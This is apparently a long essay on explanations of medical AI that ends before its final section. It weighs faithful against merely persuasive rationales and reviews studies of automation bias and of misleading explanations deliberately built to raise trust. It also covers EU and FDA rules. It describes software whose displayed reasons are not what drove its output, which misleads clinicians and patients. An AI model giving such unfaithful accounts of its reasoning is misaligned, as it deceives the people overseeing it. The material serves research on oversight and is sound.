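| Explanation with all four features | Shown | Shown | 98.9% | 10% |
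| Explanation with none of the four | Absent | Absent | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with only the wanted features | Absent | Shown | 98.2% | 88% |

The most misleading explanation raised trust almost tenfold, though it had about the same fidelity as the explanation that left trust at 10%. The students' written comments confirmed that they had mainly looked for race and gender.

Each row covers only about ten people, so the exact percentages mean little, but the gap between the top two rows and the bottom two is too wide to dismiss. The students also judged a whole model hypothetically and did not use its advice on any defendant. The researchers deliberately made the explanations misleading, so the experiment shows that explanations can mislead people, but not how often ordinary methods do so by accident.

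#### Testing instead of explaining

A sceptic may object that hospitals don't need explanations to find these problems. A hospital can measure accuracy separately for men and women, or try the software on another hospital's patients, and either test gives a firmer answer than a list of features. Ghassemi and colleagues make a similar point in their critique of explanations in medicine.

But testers can compare only the groups they think to compare. They wouldn't report accuracy separately for portable and fixed scanners unless they already suspected that the type of scanner mattered. A faithful explanation can give them a reason to suspect this, and a test can then confirm it. Lakkaraju and Bastani found some support for letting people investigate. When six other law students could explore different explanations of the same model, including explanations broken down by race or gender, only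 one trusted it. Clinicians may find it harder to spot a problem than law students looking for the word "race". In one experiment, clinicians gained little from seeing a biased model's explanations.

### Whether people notice an unfaithful explanation

Unfaithful explanations would do less harm if people reacted badly to them. Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, tested whether people do with 327 members of the public, of whom 286 gave usable answers. Participants classified 15 tweets as offensive or not, then classified them again while seeing a program's labels. The program was 97%, 76% or 3% accurate. Some participants saw highlights on four words in each tweet that had strongly influenced the label, some saw highlights on four random words, and some saw no highlights.

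The researchers checked faithfulness by deleting everything except the four words and running the program again. The program gave the original label at least 97% of the time with the influential words and about three-quarters of the time with the random words. Guessing would have matched the label half the time.

Accuracy affected trust most. Every version of the 97% accurate program scored higher on a trust questionnaire than every version of the 76% program, which scored higher than every version of the 3% program. Faithfulness mattered for the 76% program, where average trust was 2.6 with the influential words highlighted, 2.2 with random words highlighted and 2.6 with no highlights. For the 97% program, average trust was 2.7 with either kind of highlight and 3.0 with none.

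Participants' behaviour was less encouraging for advocates of faithful explanations. When the 97% program was wrong and participants had at first been right, they switched to the wrong label 36% of the time with faithful highlights, 17% with random ones and 6% with none. The faithful highlights apparently made the program's occasional mistakes more convincing. There was on average less than one such mistake in 15 tweets, so this evidence is thin, and Papenmeier and colleagues call their behavioural results ambiguous.

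The random highlights also made no sense as explanations, so participants could have objected to them for that reason without caring whether the highlighted words had influenced the program. The experiment therefore did not test explanations that make sense but are false, the case that matters most in medicine. Papenmeier and colleagues left that case to future work. The bail experiment included such explanations, and they misled most of the students. Neither study tested clinicians.

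### Models simple enough to be their own explanation

In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued more radically that designers of software for high-stakes decisions should look for a simple model before they resort to one that nobody can follow. A separate explanation that matched a model in every respect would be the model itself, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere, and its reader can't know where. Rudin also denied that simple models have to be less accurate. When the data are a table of meaningful measurements, such as age, blood pressure and past admissions, many different models usually perform about equally well, and some of them are likely to be simple.

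The bail experiment gives Rudin's view some unintended support. Lakkaraju and Bastani's "black box" was itself a set of if-then rules, which they hid from most of the students. Of those who saw the rules, about nine in ten refused to trust the model, and they needed no explanation from a second program. (Lakkaraju and Bastani themselves write that complex models typically perform better.)

Post-hoc explanations of image models also support Rudin's worry. Hildt describes a project in which researchers trained three neural networks to grade dementia from brain scans. All three were more than 82% accurate, but LIME, the method that fits a simple model near each case, highlighted partly different brain regions for each network. The networks may have relied on different regions, or some of LIME's explanations may have been inaccurate. A neurologist could not tell which from looking at the three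 coloured scans.

But this example also shows the limits of Rudin's remedy. A brain scan or a chest X-ray is a grid of brightness values that mean nothing on their own, so a short list of rules about individual pixels would neither work nor make sense to anyone. Language models process text, which is even less like a table of measurements, and nobody has written a decision tree that can read a patient's notes and answer a doctor's follow-up questions.

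Rudin anticipated part of this objection and pointed to image networks that compare parts of a new picture with parts of stored examples, then add up the similarities. A doctor can see which comparisons contributed to the result, but not why the network rated two patches of lung as similar, and the rating may depend on features other than the ones she notices. Designers can also have a neural network detect findings such as fluid or an enlarged heart, then use a simple formula to combine them into a risk. Doctors could inspect the formula but not how the network detected the findings. So Rudin's case is strong for risk scores built from hospital records, partial for images and weak for free text.

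### Deception and consent

The third argument concerns honesty:

1. A doctor who reads a reason under a piece of advice will take it to be the reason for the advice.
2. If it had little effect on the output, she now holds a false belief, and the designer could have foreseen this.
3. Fostering a false belief in order to change someone's decision is deception, even if every medical statement is true.
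4. Designers should not deceive doctors, or deceive patients through them.

A designer does not have to lie to be persuasive. The designer can truthfully report "consolidation in the right lower lobe" on the woman's X-ray, but the doctor infers something false from where the phrase appears on the screen.

Faithful explanations also matter to patients, who consent to treatment partly based on what doctors tell them. Hildt writes that autonomous decisions require adequate knowledge of the options, and that people who use unexplained software can decide only whether to rely on it. Someone given a false explanation may be worse off, because she doesn't know that anything is missing. Suppose the doctor recommends a bronchoscopy, in which a specialist passes a camera into the lungs, and mentions that the software also detected the consolidation. The patient thinks that the doctor and the software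 independently found the same thing. If she had known about the scanner's mark, she might have asked for another scan first.

A designer could label the text "Findings that support this diagnosis" and note that these may not be the software's reasons. That would be honest, and it might be enough for some doctors. But Lakkaraju and Bastani told their participants beforehand that the explanations were correlational and not causal, and 88% of those who saw the most misleading one still trusted the model. A less technical warning might have worked better, but a designer who relies on a warning ought to test whether readers understand it.

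A harder objection to answer is that consent has never required an account of how advice was reached. Surgeons explain an operation's risks, benefits and alternatives, but not the hunch that first made them suspect appendicitis, and patients don't usually ask about it. The best reply is to require disclosure only of what would change a reasonable person's decision. That excludes most details of a neural network, but includes the fact that an apparent second opinion was not actually one.

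Even then, the argument gives a reason to avoid false accounts, but no reason to provide true ones. A screen that shows only "pneumonia, 80%" deceives nobody. Someone who cares only about deception could accept unexplained software, as long as the doctor admits she doesn't know why it gave its answer. And a faithful account might not help the patient much. Hildt cites Jenna Burrell's distinction between software that is opaque because a company keeps it secret, because its users lack technical training, or because it is so complex. A faithful list of influential features reduces the complexity, but it can leave an untrained patient just as confused.

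### Responsibility

The last argument starts from the fact that somebody has to answer for the decision:

1. Doctors are responsible for the decisions they make with software's help.
2. It is fair to hold someone responsible for relying on a thing only if she could find out what she was relying on.
3. A doctor with an unfaithful explanation cannot find out. She believes that she relied on a reading of the lungs, when she relied on a mark in the corner.
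4. Hospitals and courts that hold doctors responsible should therefore make sure that doctors get faithful explanations.

The second premise looks too strong. Doctors responsibly use blood tests whose chemistry they have forgotten and drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands. With a test, they need to know how often it is wrong and for which patients, and they need to use it as intended. The same might be enough for the pneumonia network.

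One objection to unfaithful explanations is that they obscure who is responsible for an error. A doctor who receives a blood result knows that she is relying on the laboratory, which is responsible for its part. A printed rationale encourages her to check the network's reasoning and approve it. If the network turns out to be wrong, her hospital can point out that she reviewed the reasons, even though those reasons had little to do with the error. With an unexplained output, it would at least have been clear who could check what.

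Another solution is to move responsibility from doctors to developers. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing healthcare providers are lobbying the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of devices based on generative AI. The groups argue that the companies that make the devices are best equipped to evaluate them. If they succeed, the case for faithful explanations will apply less to doctors and more to the companies, whose engineers would have to establish why a patient came to harm and could not do so from an explanation that misreported how the model reached its output.

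### What the law requires

Some of these arguments appear in legislation, in language meant to cover many kinds of software. A company selling software that gives plausible but unfaithful rationales would want to know whether the software complies.

#### The European Union

The EU's general law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include most medical AI. According to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*, only a narrow group of devices can fall outside this category, such as certain low-risk ones that their makers may certify themselves. The industry had lobbied for an exemption, and DIGITALEUROPE complains in *AI omnibus* (2026) that medical-device companies still face overlapping duties under the AI Act and the older device rules.

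Article 13, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the maker of a high-risk system to make it transparent enough for deployers (the hospitals and other organisations that use it) to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The maker must also provide "concise, complete, correct and clear" instructions that include the system's accuracy, its known risks and, "where applicable", its capacity to provide information relevant to explaining its output.

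Hospitals cannot yet rely on any of this, because the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the duties on high-risk systems. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the part of the Act that contains Article 13 will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in the areas listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, including medical devices.

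An unfaithful rationale could probably meet the wording of Article 13. The article does not require a reason for each output, and the phrase "where applicable" lets a maker offer none. If a maker offers a rationale, the word "correct" applies to the instructions. A manual would be incorrect if it described the rationale as the network's own reasoning, but not if it described it as supporting medical information. The best argument against such a product is that a doctor who takes the rationale to mean that the network detected a consolidation has misinterpreted the output. Article 14, on human oversight, strengthens that argument because it requires that overseers be able to "correctly interpret" a system's output and stay aware of automation bias. However, neither article includes a test of faithfulness, so a regulator would have to read one into them.

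Article 86 lets people demand "clear and meaningful explanations" when a significant decision based on a high-risk system's output harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. According to the online guide *EU AI Act Article 86*, the deployer must provide it, even if a human took part in the decision. But the right covers only systems listed in Annex III, which include software that sorts emergency calls or triages emergency patients, and software that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for healthcare. A pneumonia network is high-risk because it is a medical device, not because it is listed in Annex III, so the woman on the ward would have no right to an explanation under Article 86.

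It is unclear when Article 86 starts to apply. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a legal alert, gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for all remaining provisions that the amending law did not postpone. Article 86 was not postponed, so it seems to apply already. But the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk are postponed until December 2027, and a hospital could argue that until then there are no high-risk systems to which the right to an explanation applies.

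Suppose the right does apply, and a triage nurse moved a patient down the queue because the software's rationale cited a normal heart rate. The software had relied mostly on the patient's age. Because the nurse believed the rationale, the hospital can truthfully reply that the software recommended a low priority, that she agreed, and that the heart rate was a main element of her decision. The patient would receive an accurate account of the nurse's reasons but a false impression of how the software reached its recommendation. A court might decide that such an explanation isn't "meaningful", but the text doesn't settle the matter.

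#### The United States

In the United States, clinical decision support software is exempt from device regulation only if, among other conditions, a professional can "independently review the basis" of each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software. Software that fails this test is still legal to sell, but the FDA can regulate it as a device.

In the latest version of its guidance, issued on 29 January 2026, the FDA considers that software for urgent decisions fails the test, because a professional is unlikely to have time for an independent review and automation bias gets worse under time pressure. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency previously dealt with urgency under a different condition and still has not defined "time-critical".

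"Basis" could mean the medical grounds for the recommendation, in which case a correct but unfaithful rationale could pass. For example, a language model might read a patient's notes, recommend an antibiotic, and cite her symptoms and a treatment guideline. A doctor can check the symptoms, read the guideline and reach their own conclusion. The doctor would then not be relying primarily on the software, however it had produced its answer.

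"Basis" could also mean whatever led the software to its recommendation, and parts of the guidance support this reading. The FDA writes that understanding "how the logic was applied for the patient" helps professionals. One of its examples is software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram and was trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. This software fails the test partly because doctors get no information about "the key variables that influenced the recommendations". A list of variables that had not influenced them would not provide that information. For older kinds of software, the two readings rarely conflict. A program that matches a patient's kidney disease to the treatments in a guideline can show the matching rule, which is both the medical justification for its recommendation and the actual cause of it.

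The wording of the mammogram example comes closer to requiring faithfulness than anything else in either legal system, but it has little force. The guidance is not binding, and makers may use other approaches that enable independent review. The FDA says some developers may need to test usability, but it describes no test of whether the variables shown on the screen are the ones that affected the output. A maker could therefore submit a plausible list in good faith without ever checking it.

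The review test also leaves out much of the software in this debate, because software that advises patients directly or reads medical images counts as a device however well it explains itself. Its makers must instead satisfy the FDA that it is safe and effective, which has more to do with whether the software works than how it works.

The FDA has not yet decided how to treat generative AI. In August 2026 it published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with no legal effect, and invited comments until 19 October. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA would judge risk by how strongly a product directs its user towards an action and how much harm a wrong output could do. The FDA left open which generative products count as devices. MedTech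 Dive reported soon afterwards that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way, so the software that writes the most fluent rationales has the least clear legal position.

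## The case for tested performance in place of explanations

When the FDA reviews software that reads X-rays, it mainly wants to know whether the software works. Some doctors and philosophers think clinicians should judge it the same way. In their view, a doctor who sees "pneumonia" on the screen should ask how often the software has been right in careful tests, and no explanation, persuasive or faithful, should decide whether she trusts its advice about a particular patient.

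### Where a model looked and what it saw

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam made a well-known medical version of this argument in 2021. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) describe and dispute it in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*. Ghassemi and colleagues accept that explanations can help people study a model across many cases, but they don't think explanations help with a single case, because the reader often cannot tell whether the explanation of one output is sensible and falls back on unsupported intuition.

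Saliency maps show the problem most clearly. Suppose the map on the woman's X-ray is bright over the right lower lobe, where her doctor sees consolidation. The map would look the same whether the network had responded to the consolidation, a chest drain or the grain of the image in that area. It shows only that the network used this area, so the doctor has to infer for herself that the network found consolidation. *Designing Interpretable ML System to Enhance Trust in Healthcare* (2023) calls this an interpretability gap. According to *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), pathologists tend to fill the gap with their own assumptions and credit the software with human-like reasoning.

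Even a perfectly faithful saliency map would show only a location. As Grote (2023) puts it in *The Allure of Simplicity*, saliency maps show clinicians "where to look but not what to see". Sometimes the clinician already knows where to look. A radiologist who has found a lesion on a mammogram and is deciding whether to order a biopsy learns nothing from a map that highlights the lesion.

Cinà and colleagues reply that the gap mostly affects images, because a single pixel means nothing on its own. Entries in a health record do have meaning, so if the software reports that a patient's glucose and body mass index drove a prediction, a clinician may be able to judge whether that is reasonable. This is a fair limit on the argument, although a list of influential entries doesn't show how the model combined them. A written rationale can have the same gap, even though it names a finding as well as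 a place. The words "consolidation in the right lower lobe" tell the doctor what the network detected only if the consolidation affected the output, and she can't establish that by reading them.

### Treatments that nobody can explain

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine has never insisted on knowing why a treatment works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium for mood disorders without fully understanding its effect. Doctors have also harmed patients by acting on convincing theories. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed they were wrong.

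According to Grote, London concluded that developers should test medical software by the same standards as other treatments, preferably in randomised controlled trials. Once software has passed, London argued, nobody needs to worry that its workings are obscure. Grote credits London with insisting that these trials measure what happens to patients, because a more accurate diagnosis does not always lead to better health. The case of the Copenhagen emergency-call software supports that demand. Hildt reports that the software detected more cardiac arrests than dispatchers did in a test on recorded calls, but its alerts made little difference in the trial.

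A standard counterexample to London's view is a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It predicted a lower risk for people with asthma than for other patients, because hospitals had been sending people with asthma straight to intensive care, where they did well. A hospital that used its predictions to decide who could go home would have endangered patients with asthma. The researchers therefore preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct.

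London answered that the network's predictions were accurate for patients who received the usual care. The mistake would have been to use them to decide who needed intensive care, because nobody had tested the network for that purpose. This diagnosis is good, but a hospital has to notice such a problem before it can avoid it, and a readable model makes the problem easier to notice.

### Trusting a reliable process

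Durán and Jongsma (2021) argued in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* that explanations cannot provide the justification people want from them. Suppose a doctor believes a network because a second program has produced a map of its reasoning. She now needs a reason to believe the second program, whose calculations she can't follow either, so the explanation hasn't justified her belief in the network.

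This argument only partly undermines the case for explanations, because people can test explanations as well as diagnoses. The engineer who covered the scanner's mark and saw the probability fall tested an explanation without having to follow every calculation in the network. But the argument does show that an untested explanation adds little, and that people trust a tested explanation on the same basis as the network it describes.

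Durán and Jongsma's alternative is computational reliabilism. It holds that a doctor may believe an output if the process that produced it gives trustworthy results most of the time. They take four signs of reliability from earlier work on computer simulations:

- Verification and validation: the outputs match known solutions and real data.
- Robustness analysis: the results do not depend on some arbitrary feature of the model.
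- A history of successful and unsuccessful use.
- The judgement of experts.

Their formal definition is a comparison of two probabilities:

P(next results trustworthy | reliable process) > P(next results trustworthy | earlier results right by luck).

A good record from a reliable process is a better guide to the future than an equally good record that came from luck. Grote finds this too weak to be useful, since a program that only slightly outperformed a poor predecessor could count as reliable. He also points out that Durán and Jongsma don't say how accurate or robust medical software has to be. A hospital therefore could not use their account to decide whether to buy the pneumonia network.

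Durán and Jongsma also separate believing a result from acting on it. They imagine reliable software warning that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Some doctors would start antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups accept the prediction and are trying to be safe, so neither testing, however extensive, nor an explanation of the prediction would show which of them is right.

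Durán and Jongsma are also less opposed to explanations than they first appear. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) noticed in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* that Durán and Jongsma describe transparency in one place as unnecessary for trust and in another as "necessary, although not sufficient".

### How far the comparison with drugs holds

In a randomised trial, researchers give a drug to some patients, chosen by chance, and not to others. The two groups are then alike on average in age, severity and everything else, so researchers can attribute a large enough difference in outcomes to the drug. The trial measures the drug's average effect among the kinds of patients who took part. This result stays useful after the trial because the tablets a pharmacy sells next year contain the same compound.

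Véliz and colleagues contrast aspirin, which works the same way every year, with algorithms that change as they receive new data. Suppose a trial tests a version of the pneumonia network that is right about 850 of 1,000 patients. The company then retrains it, and the new version is right about 880. The new version might correct 70 of the old mistakes but make 40 new ones. Doctors who had learned when to doubt the old version would now be wrong about some of those cases, and the trial would not have tested the software they were using. A company can avoid this by freezing its software, but that leaves known faults in place.

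Software that isn't updated can still become less reliable when the conditions in which it is used change. Véliz and colleagues imagine an algorithm that correctly links living near a toxic factory with a higher risk of serious cancer. If the factory closes five years later and the extra risk disappears, the algorithm may still count that postcode as a risk factor, and some patients may have surgery they don't need. Grote gives a real example from Thailand, where software for detecting diabetic eye disease had outperformed specialists during development but could not grade many of the images from a poorly lit hospital.

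Drug trials have a milder version of the same problem. Cinà and colleagues point out that trials often enrol unrepresentative patients and soon go out of date, and Grote acknowledges that philosophers dispute how far trial results transfer. But people in two hospitals have much the same biology, while the hospitals may have different scanners, record systems and lighting. A network can also rely on details such as the lettering in the corner of an X-ray, which has no bearing on how a drug works. The comparison therefore supports London's demand for trials but not the assumption that one good trial is enough. A hospital would have to check the network on its own recent patients, and again after an update or a change of equipment.

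Cinà and colleagues also object that medicine does not treat all its tools like drugs. For example, hospitals let only trained specialists operate X-ray machines, because users need to understand how the machines can fail. They further argue that developers can both test and explain a model, using explanations to discard a medically implausible one before they pay for a trial. Ghassemi and colleagues could accept this second point, since they allow explanations that help people study a model as a whole. The remaining dispute is over what to show the doctor at the bedside.

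### What a test can say about one patient

Grote also raises the main objection to relying on tests, that average performance may not show whether software is reliable in an individual case. Suppose the network is right about 90 of 100 patients. The doctor looking at the woman's X-ray wants to know whether it is wrong about her.

Defenders of testing can reply that a hospital can measure accuracy for different groups of patients as well as the overall average. Suppose 80 of the 100 patients had X-rays from a fixed scanner, and the network was right about 76 of them (95%). The other 20 had portable scans, and it was right about only 14 (70%). A doctor who is right 80% of the time on her own would get 90 right by always following the network. If she followed it for fixed scans and used her own judgement for portable ones, she would get 92 right (76 plus 16). The screen could help her do this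 by displaying "right for 70% of similar patients", without explaining how the network works.

*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang et al., 2026) recommends that clinical software show the AI's tested performance. It relies on an experiment with 272 participants that compared five ways of telling people about an AI's performance. Participants made better decisions when told how the AI had performed on similar past cases, but not when told its overall accuracy.

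The participants were not doctors, however, and the task was not medical. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) appears to be an earlier report of the same experiment, with the same number of participants and several of the same authors. The researchers recruited American adults online and asked them to guess whether people in California earned more than $80,000 a year, given facts such as age, education and working hours. Each participant judged 40 people for a bonus. One of the five "ways" was a control with no AI.

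| What participants saw | Average share correct |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's answer | 79.0% |
| The answer, and that the AI is right 80% of the time | 79.6% |
| The answer, and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| The answer, the 80% figure, and the AI's accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did reliably better than people with no AI, and the gains were small. Anyone who had just copied the AI's answers would have scored 80%. With about 55 people in each group, the 2.5-point gap between the similar-people group and those who saw only the AI's answer could be due to chance.

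To calculate accuracy for similar people, the researchers trained a decision tree on the AI's past successes and mistakes. The tree sorted people into groups by their recorded characteristics, and the screen showed how often the AI had been right about each person's group. The researchers chose the AI's mistakes so that this figure was low for half of them, which made it a useful warning, and misleadingly high for the other half.

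Compared with people who saw only the AI's answer, participants who saw the figure had about 45% lower odds of following a wrong answer when the figure was low, but nearly 90% higher odds when it was misleadingly high. Across all the AI's wrong answers, the figure made no reliable difference to these odds. The improvement came mostly from right answers, where the odds of following the AI more than doubled. Confidence scores had a similar pattern of effects.

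The experiment does not support Wang's statement that information about similar cases was "especially valuable" when the AI was wrong but confident. In those cases, this information made people more likely to follow the AI than seeing its answer alone did. They followed it somewhat less than people who saw a confidence score, but the difference was not statistically significant. The experiment was also a poor test of which kind of information is better, because Behzad and colleagues used only cases in which the similar cases and the confidence score agreed.

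Participants learned whether they were right after every answer, which may have taught them how much weight to give the figures. Doctors often wait days to learn whether a diagnosis was right, and sometimes never find out. Studies of other non-medical tasks offer some support. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) studied 225 participants who judged fake reviews, satellite images or birds. They found that telling people how an AI performed on particular groups of cases could make people and AI more accurate together.

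Confidence scores are easier to produce, since most networks already calculate one. They help only if they are well calibrated, so that a network reporting 80% confidence is right about 80% of the time. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) notes that many algorithms, especially deep neural networks, are poorly calibrated. Durán and Jongsma agreed in *Response to our reviewers* (2021) that measures of uncertainty could be combined with the other signs of reliability.

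Figures for similar patients are weak in a different way, because narrow groups contain few people. If the 70% for portable scans came from 20 past patients, the true figure could plausibly be from about 50% to 85%. With 500 patients, the margin would shrink to about four points either way. A hospital can include more patients by defining "similar" more loosely, but the figure is then less relevant to the woman on the ward.

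Even so, these figures have an advantage over a rationale, because a hospital can collect all the patients for whom the screen displayed 70% and count how often the network was right. It can't check "consolidation in the right lower lobe" in that way, because the phrase doesn't give a probability that the advice is right.

From the figure, the doctor knows that the network is wrong about six of the 20 portable scans but not which six, and a faithful explanation could help her pick them out. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can make clinicians and software more accurate together and help clinicians justify their decisions. The hospital also has to know which groups to count. A decision tree like Behzad's can search for them, but only among recorded characteristics. If the hospital doesn't record which scanner took each X-ray, the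 woman's doctor will see the average for all patients, and an engineer may need a faithful explanation to discover that the scanner matters.

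## How often clinicians follow wrong advice and reject right advice

People who favour persuasive explanations worry mainly that doctors will reject good advice, while people who favour faithful ones worry mainly that doctors will accept bad advice. To compare the harm from these mistakes, one needs to know how often the software gives good and bad advice, how often doctors respond wrongly to each, and how much each mistake harms the patient.

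### Following wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice despite evidence that it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes the best-known medical experiment on it, in which Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rate each on the standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the researchers had made up but presented as an AI system's. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the rest. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong, and the evidence against them was in the mammograms themselves.

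| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference to the radiologists' accuracy when the suggestion was right. It helped a lot when the suggestion was wrong, but even the very experienced radiologists then gave the wrong rating more than half the time.

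These figures overstate the harm of wrong advice because they compare it with right advice instead of with no advice. Suppose a doctor is right 60% of the time alone, 80% with right advice and 20% with wrong advice. The gap between right and wrong advice is 60 points, but wrong advice lowers her accuracy by only 40 points from what she achieves alone. The other 20 points are the gain from right advice.

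The same caution applies to a randomised trial with a real language model. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. Half received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

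Three other physicians, who did not know which group they were marking, scored the participants' reasoning. The average score was 84.9% in the group given unaltered recommendations and 73.3% in the group given the flawed set, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Participants' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. Only half of the flawed group's recommendations, those for three cases, contained errors, so the drop in those cases was probably about twice the average drop. Viewing the recommendations was optional, and about 70% of participants in both groups did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

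Other studies found smaller differences. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (2026), clinicians diagnosed 62.5% of cases correctly when the software suggested the right diagnosis and 40.0% when it suggested a wrong one. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026), a pilot study mostly of nurses, participants trusted wrong recommendations less than right ones on average but still accepted half of the wrong ones.

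Clinicians have some ability to tell right advice from wrong. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found 13 studies that reported results separately for right and wrong advice. Wrong advice often made clinicians less accurate, but they agreed with it less often than with right advice, and experts were less likely to be misled.

### Learning from patients' outcomes

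Doctors might also discover that software is wrong by watching what happens to their patients. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two online experiments with a total of 223 people who said they worked as doctors. Each saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease, one at a time, and decided whether to give each patient an unproven drug. An AI system had supposedly labelled 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. The labels had no connection to how well the drug worked. After each decision, the participant learned whether the patient had recovered.

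In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "high" patients and 56% of the "low" ones. For every 30 patients in each group, about ten fewer "low" patients were treated and five fewer recovered. Afterwards the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100, where the correct answer was 50. They rated it 69.5 for "high" patients and 51 for "low" ones.

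The drug in the second experiment was useless, because 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The 118 physicians still gave it to 78% of the "high" patients and 37% of the "low" ones. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2, respectively, when the correct rating was zero.

The first result is easier to excuse than the second. In the first experiment, an average physician treated about 27 "high" patients, of whom 19 recovered, and 17 "low" patients, of whom 12 recovered. The recovery rates were the same, but with so few patients, this could also have occurred if the real difference were 20 percentage points. A physician who initially believed the labels therefore had only weak evidence against them. In the second experiment, an average physician left 19 "low" patients untreated, and about 13 of them recovered, roughly the same proportion as among the patients she treated. That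 should have made her doubt the drug, whatever she thought of the labels.

Vinas and colleagues concede that their experiments can't fully separate bias from sensible deference. Physicians learn to work within established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to, and here they knew nothing about the disease or whether anyone had tested the AI. But there was no sign that scepticism about AI protected them. In the first experiment, neither the physicians' attitudes to AI nor their opinion of this system's reliability had a detectable effect on whom they treated.

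### Rejecting right advice

In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) found, by contrast, that rejecting correct advice reduced accuracy more than following wrong advice did. They had 125 participants from ten countries look for bleeding in 50 head CT scans. Each participant read every scan in three separate sessions: once without AI, once with the AI's answer, and once with the answer and annotations on the scan. Participants rejected correct advice mostly when they were very uncertain.

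*The Lancet Digital Health* published the study in 2026. Yesil (2026), in *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans*, reports that 50 of the participants were radiologists, and the other 75 were trainees or doctors from other specialties. When the AI was right and its answer came with annotations, the odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.84 times the odds without AI. For someone who is right about 80% of scans alone, that would mean about 88%. (Whether explanations also help when the AI is wrong is a separate matter.)

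The AI was right about 80% of the scans, so participants had four times as many opportunities to reject right advice as to follow wrong advice. The study therefore shows which mistake had the larger total effect, but not that doctors are more prone to reject right advice than to follow wrong advice.

*Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (2025) covers 1,034 decisions by examiners who assessed Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer, before and after seeing an AI system's suggestion. Their final diagnosis was correct more than four-fifths of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only about a third of the time when it was wrong. About a quarter of all final diagnoses were wrong, and more than half of these errors followed a correct suggestion. Correct suggestions were so much more common that rejecting even a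 small share of them led to more errors than following wrong ones.

Right suggestions were also more likely to correct a non-expert's mistake than an expert's. Experts make fewer mistakes, but the confidence that protects them from wrong advice may also make them dismiss right advice, and specialists may dismiss much of it. The pilot study with nurses contrasts its results with those of Küper and colleagues (2025), whose dermatologists relied more on right advice than on wrong advice but relied little on either.

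Clinicians may reject right advice because of algorithm aversion, but even a doctor who doesn't dislike software can do a bad job of combining its output with her own judgement. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, although information about the patient's background did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated the predictions as independent of what they already knew, even though both came partly from the same image. If a radiologist and an AI both identify pneumonia from the same patch of haze, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between an X-ray and a blood test.

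Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these errors, most cases should go to either a radiologist or the AI alone. Explanations at the bedside would then be largely pointless, because either the doctor would see no advice or the AI's answer would be final.

### Comparing the two mistakes

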